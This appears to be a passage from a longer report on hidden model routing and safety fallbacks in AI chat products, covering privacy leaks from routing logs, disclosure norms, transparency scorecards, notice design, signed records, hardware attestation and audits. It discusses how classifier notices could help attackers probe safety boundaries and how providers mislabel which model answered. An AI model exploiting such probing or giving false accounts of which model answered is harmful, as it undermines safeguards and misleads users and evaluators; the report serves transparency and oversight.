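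The result missed the 0.75 target Chen had set in advance and is far too weak to identify one employee reliably. An employer could still use it to draw up a list of people to watch, most of whom might have asked nothing unusual. A third router, which sorts requests by subject, gave 0.92. Chen calls that an upper estimate because the router's labels helped select the messages given to the labelling models.

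Chen also tested ways to hide the pattern. One rule sent the second request in every pair to the model the router had not chosen for the first, so each model received exactly half of each user's requests. After an even number of requests, the totals revealed nothing. But the ordered log still contained every first choice, and an attacker who used only those reached an AUC of 0.73 after 20 requests. Without this rule, a user's total was almost as revealing as the full log, so reporting totals per person isn't safe either.

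Chen tested routers that choose models by cost and expected quality, not the safety routing in ChatGPT or Claude. The privacy problem could be worse with safety routing, because a record of the router's choice can reveal that a message was classified as sensitive. Under Anthropic's current rules, a switch from Opus 5.5 to Opus 4.8 suggests that the cyber classifier fired, and a field such as `safety_route: true` could suggest that someone was in distress. A published log could therefore reveal a volunteer's crisis or, if the classification was wrong, falsely suggest one.

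#### Chen's own handling of the data

Chen did not release a table of individual requests, because token counts and router scores could link a row to the original public conversation. The paper also lists four breaches of the study's data-handling rules. In one, Chen's AI coding assistant displayed more than 1,000 short conversation excerpts in its terminal, which sent them to the assistant's provider. These came from public datasets, but the same mistake with volunteers' private logs would be much more serious. Anyone who uses an AI agent to analyse logs should assume that whatever the agent reads leaves the machine, unless the model runs locally.

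### A practical standard for disclosure

Researchers can publish their own test conversations much more freely than volunteers' conversations. If a tester wrote every message herself and none is dangerous, she can release the complete records after removing tokens and account details. A volunteer's record may contain medical facts, an employer's code or details about people who never agreed to take part.

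| Material | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| The test plan, harmless messages, relevant fields, client versions and all results, including those with no switch | Publish |
| A finding that the provider switched models or showed the wrong name | Send it to the provider shortly before publication, so that it can correct errors |
| A way past a safeguard, or a fault that exposes other people's data | Report it at once and keep the details confidential for an agreed period |
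| Dangerous prompts, harmful answers and exact wordings that a classifier missed | Give the provider what it needs to fix the problem; publish only the subject and the counts |
| Volunteers' conversations and individual routing records | Withhold them; publish totals pooled across many people |
| Login tokens, cookies and account identifiers | Remove them from every copy that leaves the researcher's machine |

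How much warning the provider needs depends on whether there is something dangerous to fix. Longpre and colleagues say security vulnerabilities are usually kept confidential for 90 days. A wrong model name normally gives attackers nothing to exploit, so a three-month delay would mainly keep customers uninformed. Chen told the makers of the three routers about the results six days before submitting the paper, explaining that the aim was to correct facts because there was no defect to patch in the usual sense. One or two weeks would give a large company a fairer chance to find the right engineer.

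The notice should contain the evidence the provider needs to check the claim, including request identifiers, times in UTC, the account's plan and the client version. The researcher should give a publication date and keep to it if nobody replies. She shouldn't offer the provider a veto, but she should correct any mistakes it identifies and print its explanation even if she disagrees. The provider may be able to confirm the finding from its own records, as OpenRouter did after Parikh's report.

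If a researcher withholds dangerous prompts, others still need a way to check her counts. She can publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld file and let an independent researcher with suitable safeguards examine the contents. She should also ask volunteers for separate permission to analyse their records, to share them with the provider and to publish anything from them. A volunteer may be happy to help measure a router but not want the provider to know which account reported it.

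## What do providers disclose, and can it be verified?

A provider knows which model answered each message and whether a classifier intervened, so it could tell users what outsiders try to infer. Two recent studies found that AI companies publish a good deal about safety, but outsiders can check little of it against the product.

### The Silent Updates scorecard

*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what companies disclose about changes to a model after its release. It calls a change silent if it materially affects what users see and the company doesn't disclose it publicly. A new routing rule can qualify even when the model stays the same.

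One person scored nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. The scoring used 29 questions, and the evidence had to come from public documents, terms of service or ordinary API access. On average, the companies earned 16.4 of 37 possible points. The same person scored seven hosting services, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, on a separate set of four questions. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported each score.

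None of the seven companies that run a chatbot as well as an API discloses the exact model version behind its chatbot. The name "GPT-5" isn't enough, because it covers a family of models rather than a snapshot, which is a fixed version that doesn't change after release. Of the seven, only Mistral includes changes to its chatbot in its developer change log.

| What the company provides | Companies |
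|---|---|
| A change log | 8 of 9 |
| Entries about changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 of 9 |
| Entries that point out safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| The exact model version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Chatbot changes in the developers' change log | 1 of 7 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to match the model they are using to its safety evaluation | 0 of 9 |

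(For the second row, the paper's text has four companies, but its score is three.)

The match in the last row fails for GPT-5, for example, because OpenAI's system card doesn't identify the snapshot that produced its safety results. The card reports results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, while the API offers a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. Anthropic came closest to passing, because it states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released snapshot. But the model name in an API response is the company's own claim, and nothing public shows that the API runs the same weights, system prompt and classifiers that the company tested.

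Abraham and Bucknall stress that a low score reflects missing public evidence, not misconduct. They did not measure routing because, they say, no company in their sample discloses the route in its API responses. That statement is out of date for Anthropic's safety fallbacks. They consulted many of their sources in May 2026, and the next month Anthropic launched Fable 5, which provides a record of each fallback. They also found that six of the nine companies have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could discourage it, which makes independent checks harder.

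### What the transparency index measured

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score fell from 58 the year before to 41. Part of the fall may come from a harder test, since only nine indicators stayed the same.

On average, companies met 37% of the indicators on safeguards built into the model, 67% of those on rules for its behaviour, 69% of those on release practices and 75% of those on safeguards for products and developers. Anthropic and OpenAI did better on both kinds of safeguards, meeting 80% of the indicators on safeguards built into the model and 100% of those on safeguards for products and developers.

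Eight of the 13 companies listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, and five explained which risk each safeguard addressed. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well the safeguards worked, and no company released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat such tests. All 13 published a change log, but Wan and colleagues name six that had no public system for numbering and retiring versions. Abraham and Bucknall's results suggest that having a change log is a weak sign of openness, because most logs they examined announced new models but left out changes to existing ones.

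A company could score well on the index and still reroute messages silently, because none of the 100 indicators covers whether a company tells users when a safeguard changes which model answers. The 2025 edition also replaced its earlier indicators on whether companies explain enforcement decisions and allow appeals. Wan and colleagues assessed each company's flagship model as of May 2025, so they scored OpenAI on o3, months before users discovered the safety router in ChatGPT.

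### What a useful notice contains

The disputes over ChatGPT, Codex and Claude suggest what a provider should tell a user when it intervenes. Suppose a classifier flags a question about a weakness in a company's login page, and a second model answers it.

| Part of the notice | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Requested model | Model A | Records the user's choice, even if the menu changes later |
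| Answering model | Model B, with its exact version | Lets evaluators credit the right model |
| Type of intervention | Different model, whole answer | Also covers changes to the requested model's own answer |
| Category of reason | Cybersecurity | Distinguishes a safety check from a usage limit or an outage |
| Time and duration | 09:14 UTC, this message only | Warns the user if later messages will also go to Model B |
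| Choices | Stop, edit the message or ask for a review | Gives the user a way to decline or appeal |
| Machine-readable copy | The same fields in the server's response | Lets software count interventions |

Claude's apps and Codex already display some of this. The notice should include the type of intervention, because model names alone would not have revealed Fable 5's original hidden safeguard. The server should also send the reason, so the client doesn't have to infer it from a mismatch between two model names, which is what Codex did in February 2026.

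A right to decline rerouting can let the user choose between a weaker model and no answer, but it can't give her the blocked answer, or the safeguard would have no effect. An appeal, by contrast, is for correcting a mistake. The notice needs a request identifier so that staff can find the message, and if the flag applies to the whole account, the notice should also explain how to have the flag removed. Successful appeals would also let the provider count some of its false alarms.

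A notice about a cybersecurity check can be blunt, but someone in distress needs gentler wording. The app could say that a model trained for sensitive conversations answered, and link to the details. The provider should also keep the routing category out of records that an employer or colleagues can read, because it can reveal what the person asked about. Evaluators can collect machine-readable records from their own test accounts, so they don't need other people's.

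### How to give a reason without revealing the boundary

Anthropic justified hiding Fable 5's safeguard by arguing that people can probe a visible one. How much they learn from each attempt depends on what the notice contains. A notice with n possible values conveys at most log₂(n) bits, and each bit can at best halve the number of possibilities an attacker has to consider.

- A classifier score from 0 to 999 conveys up to about 10 bits.
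- "No flag" or one of four categories conveys up to about 2.3 bits.
- A plain yes or no conveys at most 1 bit.

A provider can name the broad category a request was flagged under and withhold the score, the threshold and the words that triggered the flag. It can also publish examples far from the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, such as a password-reset question and a request for working ransomware.

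Even a notice that reveals only whether the provider intervened helps an attacker who can try thousands of wordings. But a refusal reveals the same thing, as does a model switch that the attacker can recognise from the style of the answer. A notice reveals the most when the intervention would otherwise be invisible, as was the case with Anthropic's Fable 5. A provider can reduce the risk by slowing down or reviewing accounts that trigger many flags. Sending notices in a daily summary would also slow probing, but an honest user might rely on a weaker answer before the summary arrives.

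A provider could also disclose information that reveals nothing about a particular message, such as the number of flags in each category, the number of appeals and the share it upheld. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to publicly log any change to a classifier, system prompt or routing policy within a fixed period. An entry could give the date the cyber classifier changed without describing the new rule. A researcher whose results changed overnight could then check the log for an update before suspecting that the provider had flagged her account.

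The proposal would also require a new safety evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals change substantially on a fixed set of tests, and updated documentation when its answers to a large set of prompts drift measurably. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies could tune their models to the chosen tests while behaviour elsewhere drifted. Rotating the tests or keeping some private would reduce this problem but not remove it.

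### Ways to check a disclosure

A detailed notice can still be false. The available checks differ in what they prove and in whom the user has to trust.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open | Whom the user must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the client | The client displayed this model name | Whether the name is true | The provider and any software that handled the reply |
| Signed response record | The provider issued exactly this record | Whether the record is true and complete | The provider |
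| Hardware attestation | A particular program and set of weights ran on protected hardware | What happened outside that hardware | The hardware's maker and the people who checked the program |
| Auditor with inside access | The systems examined matched the company's claims at the time | Other systems and later changes | The auditor and, in a limited audit, the company |

#### Signed records

A provider creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Others can't verify a transcript of ordinary encrypted web traffic this way, because the user's device shares the session's keys and could have forged the transcript.

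The provider would tie a signature to one exchange by signing a record that contains the notice's fields and cryptographic hashes of the prompt and the answer. If a relay changed the model name, the signature would no longer match. A volunteer could also use the signature to prove that she hadn't edited her evidence. The provider should state explicitly in the record when it did not intervene, so that it can't later say it left something out.

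A provider can sign a false record, but it can't later deny having made the statement. If an auditor or a leaked log showed that a different model had answered, the signed record would be firm evidence that the provider had given a false label.

#### Trusted hardware

Cai and colleagues built and tested a service that could prove which model it ran. They used trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that even the machine's operator can't read or alter. The proof works in five steps:

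1. The provider starts the program that runs the model in a protected virtual machine, connected securely to a graphics processor (GPU) with the same kind of protection.
2. The hardware computes hashes of the software as it starts and signs a report of them, called an attestation.
3. The program creates its own encryption keys inside the protected area, so the user can confirm that her connection ends there.
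4. Each time the program loads a model under a given name, it checks that the hash of the weights is the one that belongs to that name.
5. The user checks the report's signature and compares its hashes with those of the published program.

Protection slowed Llama 3 8B moderately when Cai and colleagues ran it on one Nvidia H100 GPU. The wait for the first token rose from 65 to 71 milliseconds with one request at a time, and from 68 to 79 with 64 simultaneous requests. Total output fell by 15% with one request but only 3% with 64. They consider the 3% figure the most important to providers, which serve many people at once and charge by the token. The experiment doesn't show how much protection would slow a much larger model that runs across many GPUs.

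The provider has to adopt the system and publish the program that runs the model, but it can keep the weights secret. If it does, outsiders can confirm only that the same model name always goes with the same hash. This would expose a later swap, but someone with inside access would have to confirm that the hash belongs to the model described in the provider's safety report.

Safety routing makes attestation harder because the router and classifiers also have to read the message. If they run outside the protected area, the attestation doesn't cover them, and the user needs a separate report for whichever machine answered each message. If they run inside it, the report could include a hash of the classifier. A provider could then show that everyone's messages went through the same classifier without revealing the classifier's decision boundary. Cai and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

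#### Auditors with inside access

An auditor can examine routing rules and internal records that a company won't publish. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit for leading AI companies, with very uncertain cost estimates.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access relevant to routing | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Can turn safety classifiers on and off | The company's statements are largely true |
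| 2 | Months; $1 million or more | Internal documents, staff interviews and a check that the audited model matches the deployed one | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Continuous monitoring and authority to examine any system | The monitoring itself works as intended |
| 4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation | No unknown method of evasion or flaw in established cryptography |

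Even the lowest level would let auditors run the same prompts with and without the classifiers and measure the effect directly, which outsiders can't do. To check a promise such as "we show a notice for every fallback", an auditor could compare the server's routing records with the notices users received.

Audit results can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a company can change a system's behaviour by replacing a classifier or changing the routing rules for some users or times of day. They therefore want continuous monitoring of the parts that change fastest. In January 2026 they considered the first level achievable and expected the second to be ready by the middle of the year if companies agreed on methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They judged the two highest levels not yet feasible.

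The public would also need reasons to trust the auditor, who may depend on the company for income. Brundage and colleagues call for auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies.

### Does a hidden switch mislead paying customers?

Lex argued in September 2025 that OpenAI had delivered a different product from the one the user selected, which could support a claim under the Australian Consumer Law. That law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in business, even when it is unintentional. In Lex's view, a menu of named models implies that the chosen model will answer, so a customer who pays partly for that choice is misled if another model answers without notice. Lex added that OpenAI's later statements didn't solve the problem, because the router also acted on friendly messages.

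Lex offers this as a possible claim without analysing the law. The paper cites no provision, court ruling or regulator's decision, so it can't show how a court would treat model switching. Lex's tests, run with GPT-5 Auto, are also a poor basis for a claim.

A provider can reply that its terms and help pages allow switching, so customers know or could have known. OpenAI could point to its September 2 announcement and its launch post for GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic could point to its help pages.

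This reply works well against someone who chose an automatic setting. It is weaker against a subscriber who selected GPT-4o, saw that name on the screen and had paid before the announcement, especially since the announcement didn't mention friendly messages. It is weakest when the product displays a false name, as Perplexity's did. Permission to switch models doesn't obviously include permission to misstate which one answered. Calling the wrong label a bug may not help either, if the law doesn't require intent.

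Fable 5's original safeguard is a harder case because the model name was correct and Anthropic had described the intervention in its system card. A customer would have to argue that, despite this description, it was misleading to sell the model under its usual name without a notice when an answer had been deliberately weakened.

A customer who wanted compensation would also have to show what loss the switch caused her. That is difficult if the fallback model answered just as well, or if she can't tell which of her messages it answered. Signed records would help her identify those messages. If the provider charges the fallback model's own rate, as Anthropic does in its API, she also couldn't claim to have paid the higher price for the cheaper model's answer.
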